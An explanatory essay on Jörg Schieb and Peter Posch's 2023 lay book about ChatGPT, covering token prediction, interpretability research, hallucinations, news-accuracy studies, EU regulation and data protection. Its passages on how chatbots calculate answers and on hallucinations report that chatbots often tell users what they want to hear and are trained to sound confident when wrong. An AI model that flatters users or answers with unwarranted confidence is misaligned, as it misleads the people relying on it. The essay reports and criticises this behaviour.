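# Jörg Schieb's German explanations of ChatGPT and other AI chatbots since 2022

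## Jörg Schieb, his audience and his 2023 book on ChatGPT

Jörg Schieb (born 1964 in Osnabrück) is a German journalist who explains computers and the internet to a general audience. He works mainly for public radio and television, especially WDR (Westdeutscher Rundfunk), which serves North Rhine-Westphalia and belongs to the national ARD network. He also runs the website schieb.de. In 2023 he and Peter N. Posch published *Der Digitalschock* ("The Digital Shock"), a book for lay readers about ChatGPT and its rivals. ChatGPT is a program from the American company OpenAI that answers questions and writes texts on request.

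Schieb started out writing computer guidebooks in the 1980s, as home computers and PCs spread. He wrote for people who had just bought one, first about operating systems, programming and application software, and later about the internet. He went on to write for newspapers and magazines. According to his speaker page for the b-future event, he was one of the first to write about the internet in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and he also worked for the business paper *Handelsblatt* and the magazines *Wirtschaftswoche*, *Der Spiegel* and *Stern*. Since the mid-1990s he has worked primarily for ARD and WDR.

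Schieb appears regularly on television in "Angeklickt" ("Clicked on"), a weekly WDR segment that also runs on the news channel Tagesschau24. According to b-future, in recent years he has used it to look critically at digitisation and its consequences for society. He also appears as an expert on WDR's regional news programme "Aktuelle Stunde" and on ARD's national news programmes "Tagesschau" and "Tagesthemen". From 2011 to 2014 he contributed to an ARD advice programme on the internet, and he has written for WDR's blog "Digitalistan". Much of this audience has not sought out technology news, so explanations for them have to assume less knowledge than those in a computer magazine.

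It is harder to establish how many people bought his books. The b-future page gives more than 130 titles, sold worldwide, with a total circulation of over two million copies. A second speaker page, Digital X's *Jörg Schieb*, also gives the 130 titles but no circulation figure. Both pages were written to promote his appearances at events. Their wording is so similar that they probably draw on the same biography, so their agreement adds little, and neither cites a publisher or catalogue. Counting his books in the German National Library's catalogue would test the number of titles, though the result would depend on whether revised editions count as new titles. The total comes only from promotional texts, but a number of that order is plausible for an author who began writing software manuals in the 1980s, when new software versions kept making the old manuals useless.

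### ChatGPT at its release

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Users typed a question or an instruction in ordinary language into a text box on a web page, got a written reply within seconds, and could then ask a follow-up. ChatGPT could translate, summarise, tell jokes, and write essays or computer code, and it was free to try. OpenAI had intended it as an experiment to find out what the technology could and could not do, not as a mass-market product. Schieb and Posch quote Jan Leike, then head of a research team at the company, who told *MIT Technology Review* that the response was overwhelming. By their account, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in under two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and two years for Instagram.

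A *chatbot* is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. In *ChatGPT als digitaler Assistent*, a set of slides from the University of Siegen, Breda (2023) lists Google's Bard and Meta's Blenderbot 3 as examples besides ChatGPT. A chatbot of this kind uses a *language model*, a system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it produces likely continuations. Breda describes ChatGPT as a language model "with many tricks". *Generative AI* is a wider term for AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The user's question or instruction is called the *prompt*.

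The *training cutoff* is the date at which a model's training text ends. Schieb and Posch give April 2021 as the cutoff for the ChatGPT of early 2023. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Nowotny, in a book on AI from the Berlin publisher Matthes & Seitz, traces the word to researchers at Google in 2018. Nowotny also applies it to pictures, using it for output that is plausible in form but otherwise wrong or nonsensical.

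The public was already using AI before 2022, but it was hard to see. Meckel and Steinacker, in *Alles überall auf einmal*, another German book for general readers, point out that most people had used it daily for years inside services such as Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and Google. Schieb and Posch give the less comfortable examples of computer systems choosing what appeared in people's social media timelines and whether they got a loan. In both accounts, ChatGPT changed this by letting anyone address the machine directly and see its response.

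That gave explainers like Schieb an unusual opportunity. When he described the early internet, many of his readers had never used it, but readers of the 2023 book could try ChatGPT for themselves, and Schieb and Posch tell all of them to do so.

### *Der Digitalschock*

Redline Verlag, part of the Münchner Verlagsgruppe in Munich, published the book in 2023. Its subtitle translates as "What will remain of the hype: how ChatGPT, Bard and co. are changing our everyday life". Schieb and his co-author both sign the foreword and write as "we", so the book's claims cannot be attributed to Schieb alone. Schweitzer Online's bookseller description of *Der Digitalschock* calls the two "Digitalexperten" (digital experts), which is more a sales label than a profession.

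Details in the text suggest that they finished the book in the spring of 2023, less than half a year after ChatGPT's release. The foreword mentions that chatbots can already "understand" images, and OpenAI presented GPT-4, which accepts pictures as well as text, on 14 March 2023, according to Nowotny. In the first chapter, Google has not yet put a chatbot into its search page. On 21 April, the German parliament's technology assessment office issued a background paper on the same subject, Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), which covers the basics, the possible uses and the likely effects. Duden's publishing house followed with Drösser's *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?* (2024), whose title limits the subject to what AI does to language.

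In their foreword, Schieb and Posch rank the arrival of chatbots with the mastery of fire, Edison's light bulb and Gutenberg's press, as one of the events that divide time into a before and an after. They qualify this a little by noting that AI systems existed earlier. They therefore see ChatGPT as a "tipping point" rather than a Big Bang, and as proof that AI is useful and can move into everyday life.

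The tone is cooler a few pages into the first chapter, where they write that people tend to overrate a new technology when it arrives and underrate it over the long run. Their example is the internet, whose inventors had an indestructible data network in mind and later the quick exchange of knowledge. Nobody foresaw mass surveillance, the commercial exploitation of data or the craze for cat videos. The rule is sensible and fits the subtitle. But it also applies to the foreword, which was written within months of the event and describes chatbots as changing "simply everything" without allowing for this tendency.

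The first chapter begins with a chatty introduction, about a page and a half long, which Schieb and Posch then reveal was written by ChatGPT. It invites the reader to imagine sitting alone at a computer, unsure which search result to trust, and presents ChatGPT as the answer. Their prompt had asked for a humorous opening to a non-fiction book for general readers that would arouse curiosity and be exactly 1,900 characters long. They say they made only minimal corrections to give the text a more individual touch. They assure the reader that the rest of the book is the work of human intelligence, and ChatGPT could hardly have written it, since it had no information about anything after April 2021.

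This works well as a demonstration for beginners, because readers judge the text before they learn where it came from. It also demonstrates slightly more than Schieb and Posch acknowledge, because the printed passage runs to roughly 2,500 characters, about a third more than the prompt allowed. Either the chatbot exceeded the length limit or the corrections were more extensive than they sound. Schieb and Posch don't mention the discrepancy, and call the result astonishing, something unthinkable a year earlier.

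Schieb and Posch's explanation of ChatGPT's success also fairly describes the readers they have in mind. They argue that very few people can program or understand algorithms, and even fewer have any idea how to build an AI system, but everybody can talk and listen. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa had already offered conversation without setting off a comparable boom, which they attribute to the price of the devices and how slow the assistants still were to understand. ChatGPT was free, needed no prior knowledge and produced what they call the "wow effect". They use everyday comparisons, writing that chatting with the bot is almost as pleasant as chatting with the friendly cashier at the Turkish greengrocer's or the owner of the kiosk round the corner.

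The book has seven chapters, and Schweitzer Online reproduces all their headings.

| Chapter | Title in translation | Subjects in the section headings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI now does our work | ChatGPT's success; alarm at Google; Bard's false start; Microsoft; ChatGPT in the messenger Snapchat; the "arms race" |
| 2 | How chatbots work | The Turing test; the history of chatbots; how machines learn; what ChatGPT can and cannot do |
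| 3 | Opportunities and risks of chatbots | Alignment; AI systems from Germany; AI for all or new monopolies; more leisure |
| 4 | What it means for school, careers and the world of work | Fear of the PC in its day; "thinking work"; schools and universities; unemployment; a four-day week |
| 5 | Reality disappears | Deepfakes; chatbots as a "turbo" for fake news; chats with simulated historical figures; "the end of truth" |
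| 6 | The rules we need | Ethics; an ethics commission for AI; regulation; trustworthy AI; public debate |
| 7 | And now? | Falling training costs and rising performance; alternatives to ChatGPT; AI in office software |

The book covers a broad range of topics for one about a product only a few months old. One chapter explains the technology, while much of the rest deals with work, truth and regulation. This matches the turn towards social consequences in Schieb's television work.

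Headings, however, show what a book covers, not what it argues. One section in chapter 4 is titled "Why AI does not cause mass unemployment". An author could defend that claim by citing earlier waves of automation, a shortage of workers or the limits of the software, and each would be a separate argument. The headings in chapter 6 state that AI needs an ethics commission and regulation, but not who would sit on the commission or what it could forbid. Schweitzer Online's description gives one reason for new rules, that it will become ever harder to tell human work from the machine's, but this description is a summary written to sell the book.

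The chapter 3 heading "Alignment: clever AI makes things easier for us" is the most ambiguous of them. Among AI researchers, *alignment* means getting an AI system to do what people intend and to respect their interests. The heading could introduce that problem or simply be about convenience. The first chapter does not settle this, since it identifies Leike as the head of OpenAI's alignment team without explaining the term.

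### Updates for a printed book

Schieb and Posch admit in the foreword that a printed book, though a wonderful thing, cannot keep up with digitisation, least of all with AI, and that some of its content will be out of date by the time someone reads it. They therefore set up a companion website under the book's title, with free updates on AI and especially on chatbots. Readers who registered there with a voucher code from the foreword also received a detailed guide to operating ChatGPT, with a few "hacks" for getting more out of it. The guide was a user's manual, like those Schieb had written before, but he and Posch could revise it online.

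They were right to worry. The subtitle was among the first parts to become outdated, because Google renamed Bard. Meckel and Steinacker already list the chatbot as Gemini, "formerly Bard".

The relation between chatbots and search engines has changed further since Schieb and Posch's 2023 book. They describe how Google's management, on red alert in December 2022, called the company's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin into crisis meetings. Google's search engine was earning around 150 billion dollars a year, and management feared that nobody would ask it for a list of websites if a chatbot gave the answer directly. Schieb and Posch expected chat and search to merge, as was already happening in Microsoft's Bing.

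EU law has since put ChatGPT in the same category as Google Search. The lawyer Pfitzer (2026) reports in *ChatGPT wird VLOSE* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the Commission relied on the service's own figures. The designation brings the strictest duties in the act. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the category, which consisted of Google Search and Bing when the Commission made its first designations in April 2023.

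## How Schieb explains what chatbots do

In the first chapter of *Der Digitalschock*, under the heading "Chatbots calculate probabilities", Schieb and Posch take about a page to explain what happens between a user's question and ChatGPT's reply. They write that a chatbot first calculates what the user might mean or want, then what the user wants to see as an answer. In their account, whether this works is a matter of probability, and ChatGPT tries to show what is "probably" the best answer and words it smoothly.

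Schieb is just as concerned with what chatbots lack. He writes that ChatGPT has no personality of its own, feels nothing and never gets tired, although the rush of users sometimes overloads its servers. It doesn't think, and it doesn't "know" the answer but only calculates what ought to fit. He adds in brackets that researchers currently believe this but are not certain.

This explanation was useful for beginners in 2023 because Schieb and Posch made clear that a chatbot calculates its answers. Beginners could otherwise easily imagine a person thinking them up, for instance when the chatbot responds within seconds to the book's sample request for names for a new shop selling chocolate and sweets. Schieb and Posch are vaguer about what the machine calculates.

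### Predicting the next piece of text

Hildebrandt (2023), a computer scientist in Mainz, gives more detail in the slides *Textgenerierende KI in der Hochschulbildung*. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, which represents a point in a space with that many dimensions. The distance between two points measures how different the words are. Spelling would be a poor measure, because words with the same spelling can have different meanings and words spelled very differently can mean the same thing.

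The model learns these positions by filling gaps. Given "the _ cat", it estimates how likely each word is to fill the gap, and a large body of text supplies the right answers. Words that often fit the same gaps end up close together.

When ChatGPT replies, the gap is always at the end of the text. The model uses the conversation so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A name for the chocolate shop is therefore built token by token, each depending on everything before it. *Das Wichtigste zu ChatGPT auf einen Blick*, Selbsthilfe RLP's German checklist for lay readers, comes closer to this than the book does. It says that ChatGPT always tries to predict the next word and builds its sentences word by word.

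The model interprets the user's input and produces the answer in a single calculation, which it repeats for each token. Describing these as two separate steps is a simplification that does little harm. The word "probably" is more likely to mislead, since readers can easily take the "probably" best answer to be the one most likely to be true. The model's probabilities are about how a text continues, and a very likely continuation can still be false, which is one way hallucinations arise.

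Schieb and Posch are also somewhat inconsistent about what the calculation is supposed to find. Within a few lines they describe it as the answer the user wants to see, the best answer, and whatever ought to fit. When a user asks ChatGPT to confirm a mistaken belief, the best answer is not the yes the user wants to see. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its replies, and raters can prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. The Selbsthilfe RLP checklist mentions the influence of human feedback and warns that ChatGPT often tells people what they want to hear. Schieb and Posch come close to the same warning, but they treat pleasing the user as the same thing as answering well.

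*Der Sprachsgebrauchsautomat*, a paper for scholars and teachers of German, puts the probability account more strongly. It argues that GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, replaces meaning with probability of occurrence and stores phrases rather than knowledge. Schieb and Posch's remark in brackets leaves more room for doubt, and later research has justified it.

Interpretability researchers study what a model computes between input and output. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the model they found activity representing Texas, which the question had not mentioned. When they replaced this with the activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The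 model had evidently gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which is hard to describe as retrieving a stored phrase.

In another experiment, they gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and let it write the next one. Before the model wrote the first word of the new line, "rabbit" was already active inside it as a possible rhyme, and the line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed that word, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. The German checklist's claim that ChatGPT does not know how a sentence will end is therefore wrong at least for rhymes in this model, although the model still produces its words one at a time.

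Everything the researchers traced was calculation, so the core of Schieb and Posch's account is still correct. Their "only" now looks less accurate, because calculating what ought to fit can involve intermediate facts and planning the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the uncertainty the book expressed in brackets was still appropriate two years later.

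Schieb hedges his statement about knowing, but he could also have hedged his claim that ChatGPT feels nothing. Experiments on how a model reaches "Austin" do not settle whether it feels anything, and there is no agreed test for that.

### ChatGPT's opening to the book

ChatGPT comes across very differently in the chapter's introduction, which it wrote itself. The introduction is longer than the 1,900 characters specified in the prompt, with about 2,530 characters including spaces and about 2,150 without.

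If the authors' corrections accounted for the whole surplus, counting spaces, they would have added more than 600 characters, a quarter of the text, which would be hard to call "minimal". A few phrases look like theirs. The passage contains the word "shock" twice, as in the book's title, a remark that "everyone" is talking about ChatGPT, and a mention of the great pleasure with which "we" put the book on paper. But deleting these sentences and phrases would remove fewer than 300 characters and leave about 2,250.

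ChatGPT most likely missed the target. It writes one token after another, the tokens vary in length, and it has no built-in counter for letters. Any word processor can count 1,900 characters, so the overshoot would have made a good first lesson about chatbots.

The passage's content is a bigger problem than its length. It describes an artificial intelligence that gives people puzzled by search results "reliable, concrete answers", which is almost exactly what ChatGPT is supposed to promise. Readers with less technical knowledge may imagine ChatGPT as a "superbrain" that can answer almost any question, from the simplest equation to complex philosophy.

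The authors' opening also says that ChatGPT has a personality, and suggests asking about its favourite colour or whether it has ever been in a bar. Seven pages later, they write that ChatGPT has no personality of its own, without acknowledging the contradiction. They also undermine the opening's promise of reliability by writing that ChatGPT only calculates what ought to fit, and then discussing the factual error in Google's demonstration of Bard.

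The contrast with the web is also misleading. Much of ChatGPT's training text came from websites, including the false information and personal opinions that worry people using a search engine. These are harder to spot in a chatbot's answer because it is one fluent text, without a list of sites to compare.

This is not surprising, since Schieb and Posch had not asked for accuracy in their prompt. They got a plausible opening for an enthusiastic popular book about ChatGPT. The passage therefore illustrates their probability account better than they seem to have noticed, because it fits its purpose even though several of its claims are wrong. When they reveal who wrote it, they ask readers only whether it was a good opening, witty and likely to arouse curiosity, and do not invite them to check its claims.

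### The list of abilities

The authors use ChatGPT as a source once more a few pages later. The easiest way to find out what it can do, they write, is to ask it. They print its reply, a list of nine abilities:

- answering questions on a wide range of subjects
- translating
- writing essays, reports and articles
- writing poems, stories and song lyrics
- doing calculations
- analysing data and producing charts and graphics
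- finding patterns in data
- writing or correcting computer code
- analysing images and recognising objects and faces

Schieb and Posch comment that the list is long and that it is no wonder people already believe such systems can do a lot. They don't test any of the entries. Two pages later, they explain that ChatGPT produces text that ought to fit the question. By that explanation, asking what an AI program can do would produce a list of what AI in general can do. ChatGPT was also unlikely to have much information about itself, since its training text ended long before its release. OpenAI could have added some in later training, but the answer still wouldn't be a product specification.

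Most of the entries were fair for early 2023, but the one about images was not. The public could not show ChatGPT a photograph then, so it could not recognise objects or faces in one. In slides from 24 February that year, Breda describes chatbots as text-based communication, in which the user enters a question or task and receives an answer in natural language. GPT-4 could process pictures, but OpenAI did not give ChatGPT's paying users that function until the autumn.

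The entry on charts was half true. ChatGPT could write out a table, or code for another program to draw a chart, but it could not produce a finished graphic. Calculation also needed a warning, because the model produced digits the same way it produced words. This usually worked for small sums but often failed for long multiplications.

The false entries have since come true. ChatGPT now accepts pictures, generates them and can run code to analyse data and draw charts. It also searches the web, which was not on the list. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the share of messages in which people make, analyse or look for images and other media at 7.8 per cent, after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. The share is above 10 per cent in Brazil and Colombia. The foreword's forecast that chatbots would "surely soon" speak, listen and produce pictures was also right.

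ZNetwork's *What Germans Think About AI* quotes a survey on what people in Germany use AI for. Searching for information came first, at 72 per cent, followed by creating or improving texts, at 43 per cent. Only 16 per cent used AI to make images, video or sound, 11 per cent for calculations and 8 per cent to analyse data. Most of the entries that were doubtful in 2023 were among these less common uses.

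### Everyday life

In the foreword, Schieb and Posch predict that AI will be "literally everywhere": at work, at school, at home, in the street and on the internet. They write that people will soon feel it has always been there, and will no more want to return to life without it than to gas lamps.

Four years after ChatGPT's release, four out of five people in Germany use generative AI, and German companies are increasingly adopting it too, according to *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026), a news report from 24 November. On the same day, Lagozinski (2026), in *Unser neuer Alltag mit KI*, covered a study of how many people use AI and for what by TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation. The two articles probably draw on the same survey, so they hardly confirm each other independently. Still, four in five is a lot for a kind of program that most people had never tried before the end of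 2022. But one person in five was not using it, and having used a chatbot does not mean having AI everywhere.

Chatbots have moved further into private life than the first chapter's title, "AI now does our work", suggests. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analysed OpenAI data based on a million requests a month from adults around the world. The share of requests related to work fell from 51.6 per cent in July 2024 to 32.2 per cent in September 2026. Practical advice, such as how to repair something or get fit, is now the largest category at 28.1 per cent. Users aged 65 and over tripled their share, though only from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent.

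These figures do not show that people use AI less at work, because OpenAI left out company accounts and its programming tool Codex. Anyone who moved from a private ChatGPT account to one of those disappears from the data. The same limit applies to the fall in the share of requests for help with programming, mathematics and data analysis, from 13.5 to 4.6 per cent. A share can also shrink while the number of requests grows.

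Schieb and Posch also pass on forecasts from the industry. Engineers at Nvidia, whose processors AI companies use to train their models, expected AI to be a million times more powerful in ten years. Unnamed experts foresaw "AI factories", data centres with thousands of computers that produce nothing physical. Schieb and Posch explain what Nvidia sells, but do not point out that it profits when customers believe such a forecast. The engineers' forecast also cannot be checked without knowing what they meant by "powerful", since more computing power does not make answers better by the same factor.

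### Search and chat

Schieb and Posch consider Google's alarm justified and call chatbots an existential threat to search engines. They also think search and chat will inevitably merge, and they expect the result to combine the strengths of both, with direct answers where those make sense and conventional search where it seems wiser. But the threat and the merger do not necessarily go together. People might take their questions to chatbots without Google losing money, and Google might build in a chatbot precisely to keep those people.

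People do take their questions to chatbots. When OpenAI first published figures on German use in May 2025, writing and education were the most common uses, according to The Decoder's *Here's how Germans use ChatGPT according to OpenAI*. By autumn 2026, information searches had overtaken writing and made up 22.9 per cent of German requests, according to Dobler (2026) in *ChatGPT in Deutschland*. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) found that searches and writing each made up about one in five requests worldwide, though searches had increased less than earlier data had suggested.

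The German figure comes from the same release as Rijo's, which covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Rijo notes that OpenAI also excludes people who have opted out of having their data used for training. If careful users opt out and also search differently, the German percentage misses them. A language model sorts the requests into topics, which adds some error. The direction of the change is believable, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

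The number of people who use ChatGPT to search the web has grown much faster. The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish its average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 11.2 million as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. That is more than sixteen times the first figure and four times the threshold for a very large search engine. Some of the growth came from wider access, because OpenAI introduced search at the end of October 2024 and opened it to all users only over the following months.

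The EU has in effect accepted that search and chat have merged, at least in ChatGPT. In its press release on the August 2026 designation, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to queries by searching the web, among other things. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental health. In *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026), the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle described these as data protection rules, but the duties it listed were about illegal content, minors and mental health.

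Google has merged search and chatbots by building its chatbot Gemini into its search box. The security company Trend Micro describes this in *KI nimmt mir die Suche ab und versteht mich* and says users should not trust the results blindly. Schieb and Posch were right about the merger, but it was among their safer predictions because Microsoft had already done it with Bing and Google was visibly preparing to follow.

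Despite the supposed threat to Google's business, its search product was earning more than ever two years after the crisis meetings. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about 162 billion dollars in search revenue for 2022 and about 198 billion for 2024. Revenue could still decline later, and Google now faces pressure from regulators as well as users. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access if they meet that law's definition of a search engine.

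So far this fits reasonably well with Schieb and Posch's rule that people overrate new technologies at first and underrate them later, an idea usually credited to the American futurologist Roy Amara. Google's managers feared for their main source of income within weeks, but the money kept coming in while users' habits changed over several years. However, the rule doesn't specify when the long run begins, so a collapse in Google's revenue in 2024 could also have been made to fit it. Schieb and Posch write that a technology's long-term effects are very difficult or impossible to predict, yet they announce a few pages earlier that AI will be everywhere and explain just afterwards what Google will inevitably do.

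## Errors, data protection and advice to users

When Google presented Bard in early February 2023, it released a short animated clip in which a user asked the chatbot which new discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would suit a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers credited Webb with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Schieb and Posch use this as their main example of a chatbot's error, and their correction is accurate. The Very Large Telescope, a European instrument in Chile, took the first such picture in 2004.

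They rightly tell the story as a false start for Google, whose parent company Alphabet lost about 100 billion dollars in market value on 8 February, when the mistake became widely known. But Bard's answer is interesting to someone learning about chatbots because it was close to a true statement. On 1 September 2022 NASA had announced that astronomers had, for the first time, used Webb to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. It was Webb's first picture of such a planet, but another telescope had taken the first ever eighteen years earlier.

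### Why the wrong sentence was a likely one

We can only infer what happened inside Bard, but a chatbot that calculates likely text can easily make this kind of mistake. "Webb", "first", "image" and "planet outside the solar system" appeared together in many reports from the autumn of 2022. A sentence joining them is therefore probable, with or without the small qualification that makes it true. Simplifying the answer for a nine-year-old makes the qualification even easier to lose.

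A chatbot could also decline to answer. In 2025 experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model declines questions about people by default, and that activity representing a familiar name switches this default off. When asked which sport each person plays, the model named basketball for Michael Jordan but said it didn't know for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially switched on the activity for familiar names, it answered that Batkin played chess. If Bard worked similarly, a name as famous as James Webb's would almost certainly have led it to give some kind of answer.

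Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why training does not remove such errors. A model can learn things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from many examples, but it cannot work out arbitrary facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, from the rest of the training text. The researchers argue mathematically that a model that cannot reliably tell true sentences from false ones will also produce false ones. For arbitrary facts, they derive a rough minimum error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong directly after this training.

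Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

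OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, at 22 per cent, so a ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model ahead, but it answered only 26 per cent wrongly because it declined the other 52 per cent.

The argument about rare facts does not explain Bard's telescope error very well. Many people had written about the 2004 picture, so Bard's training text probably contained the right answer many times. The influence of similar sentences seems a better explanation, perhaps together with a tendency to always give an answer. *Warum KI halluziniert* (2025), an article on the German technology blog Basic Thinking, describes this tendency for lay readers, explaining that developers often train models to appear confident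 even when they are wrong, and that a chatbot may confirm a false statement because it fits the conversation.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

Chatbot error rates depend heavily on the questions. *ChatGPT als Recherchetool?*, a German paper on the types and causes of chatbot errors, gives a rate of almost half on the TruthfulQA test for the GPT-4 period. That figure is now out of date, and it was never an estimate for everyday use, since the test's makers deliberately chose questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

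The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested chatbots in a way closer to everyday use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, led by the BBC and including EBU member ARD, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. Some broadcasters added their own questions. Journalists then rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

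The study found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect references in 31 per cent of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20 per cent. Gemini did far worse than the other chatbots, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly in sourcing.

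The study found problems with accuracy in 20 per cent of answers, which is bad enough for news, but it did not find that nearly half were false. The broadcasters were also judging how the assistants used the broadcasters' own journalism, and they compete with the assistants for an audience. They had asked the assistants to use their material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The companies have replaced the models of mid-2025 several times since, so the figures show error rates from that summer rather than current ones.

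SBS German's *Studie zu Halluzinationen*, a notice for German speakers in Australia, calls the figures rather alarming. Its headline says that AI is not evil and just doesn't know any better. That explanation fits the invented details better than the sourcing problems, because an assistant with web search has access to the articles it misattributes.

### The training cutoff

Outdated answers have a simpler cause, the training cutoff. The book dates it to April 2021, which is probably five months too early. OpenAI's developer documentation gave September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model behind the free ChatGPT in spring 2023, and its GPT-4 technical report gives the same month. *ChatGPT & Co* (Schmitz and Janke 2023), a set of slides for a workshop at the Berlin State Library, gives only the year.

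The five-month difference mattered little to a reader in 2023, because both dates were well over a year in the past. The Webb telescope lifted off on 25 December 2021, so the training data for the ChatGPT of early 2023 included plans for the telescope but none of its discoveries. A user who typed in the question from Google's clip could at best have got a reply that the chatbot had no information on them.

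Bard gave a wrong answer about a telescope, even though Google had advertised its connection to the web from the start. Schmitz and Janke contrast Bard's web search and changing data with ChatGPT's fixed body of text. Search gives a model newer text to work from, but the model can still make mistakes when it writes an answer from that text.

A cutoff is also less sharp than the book makes it sound. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model has seen relatively little about the last months before its cutoff. Even chatbots that can search may answer from old training text instead of looking things up. In the EBU study, ChatGPT still named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

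### Personal data

The book's first chapter mentions privacy on its second page, in a sentence written by ChatGPT that lists privacy, security and ethics as questions AI systems raise but doesn't elaborate. Four pages later, Schieb and Posch urge everyone to try the chatbot but don't say there what to keep out of it. They also compare it to a friendly cashier or kiosk owner, which makes it sound like someone to confide in, although the chatbot, unlike a kiosk owner, keeps a transcript.

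Data protection was in the news around the time the book was being finished. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the models. It also objected that OpenAI told people too little about this and did not check users' ages. A fault on 20 March had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details.

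OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it on 28 April 2023, after adding information for users, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the company 15 million euros, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

German authorities sent OpenAI a list of questions instead of imposing a ban. On 4 April 2023, the Swiss data protection commissioner (EDÖB) advised users to check, before entering text or uploading pictures, what the provider will use them for. The advice is sound but demanding for a beginner, who would have to read a privacy policy even for a simple request such as names for a chocolate shop.

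DSK's *KI und Datenschutz*, joint guidance from the German federal and state authorities, is mainly for organisations that want to use AI. The authorities ask them to work out what they want to use the system for, whether that is lawful, and whether they could do without personal data. The last question is just as useful at home. For example, someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord can leave out the landlord's name and add it afterwards.

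Leaving out names does not always protect people. "The only maths teacher at our village school, who is off sick with depression" still identifies someone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely private activities, so a neighbour who types this at home will usually not be breaking it. An employer who types it at work cannot rely on the exemption. In both cases the provider has to comply with the GDPR, and information about the teacher's illness ends up on a company's server.

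With some chatbots, the main concern is the provider. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became popular in Germany in January 2025. Dieter Kugelmann, the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, said that it seemed to lack "just about everything" under data protection law, according to heise online's *Data protection at DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed the company extensive access to data such as users' IP addresses. The commissioner for Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen (2025), publicly warned of the risks on 21 February.

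In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection. Google refused to act on the report, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI*. These objections concern the app and the website. DeepSeek also publishes its models for download, and someone who runs one on their own computer sends no data to the company, though few beginners would manage this.

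Meta AI raises a different problem, because people who never chose a chatbot now have one in WhatsApp. Meta added it in Germany in March 2025, and users cannot remove it. They can turn on "Advanced Chat Privacy", which stops everyone in a chat from using the AI there. heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* describes the setting but calls it unnecessary. Meta says the AI receives only what people send to it. The setting can't stop someone in the chat from copying a message into another chatbot.

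Since 27 May 2025, Meta has used public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU to train its AI unless they object. A few days earlier, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne had rejected a request by North Rhine-Westphalia's consumer advice centre to stop the company.

### Using a chatbot, step by step

Schieb and Posch scatter their practical advice over the first chapter, giving some of it as examples rather than rules. A beginner would start with their invitation to try ChatGPT for free.

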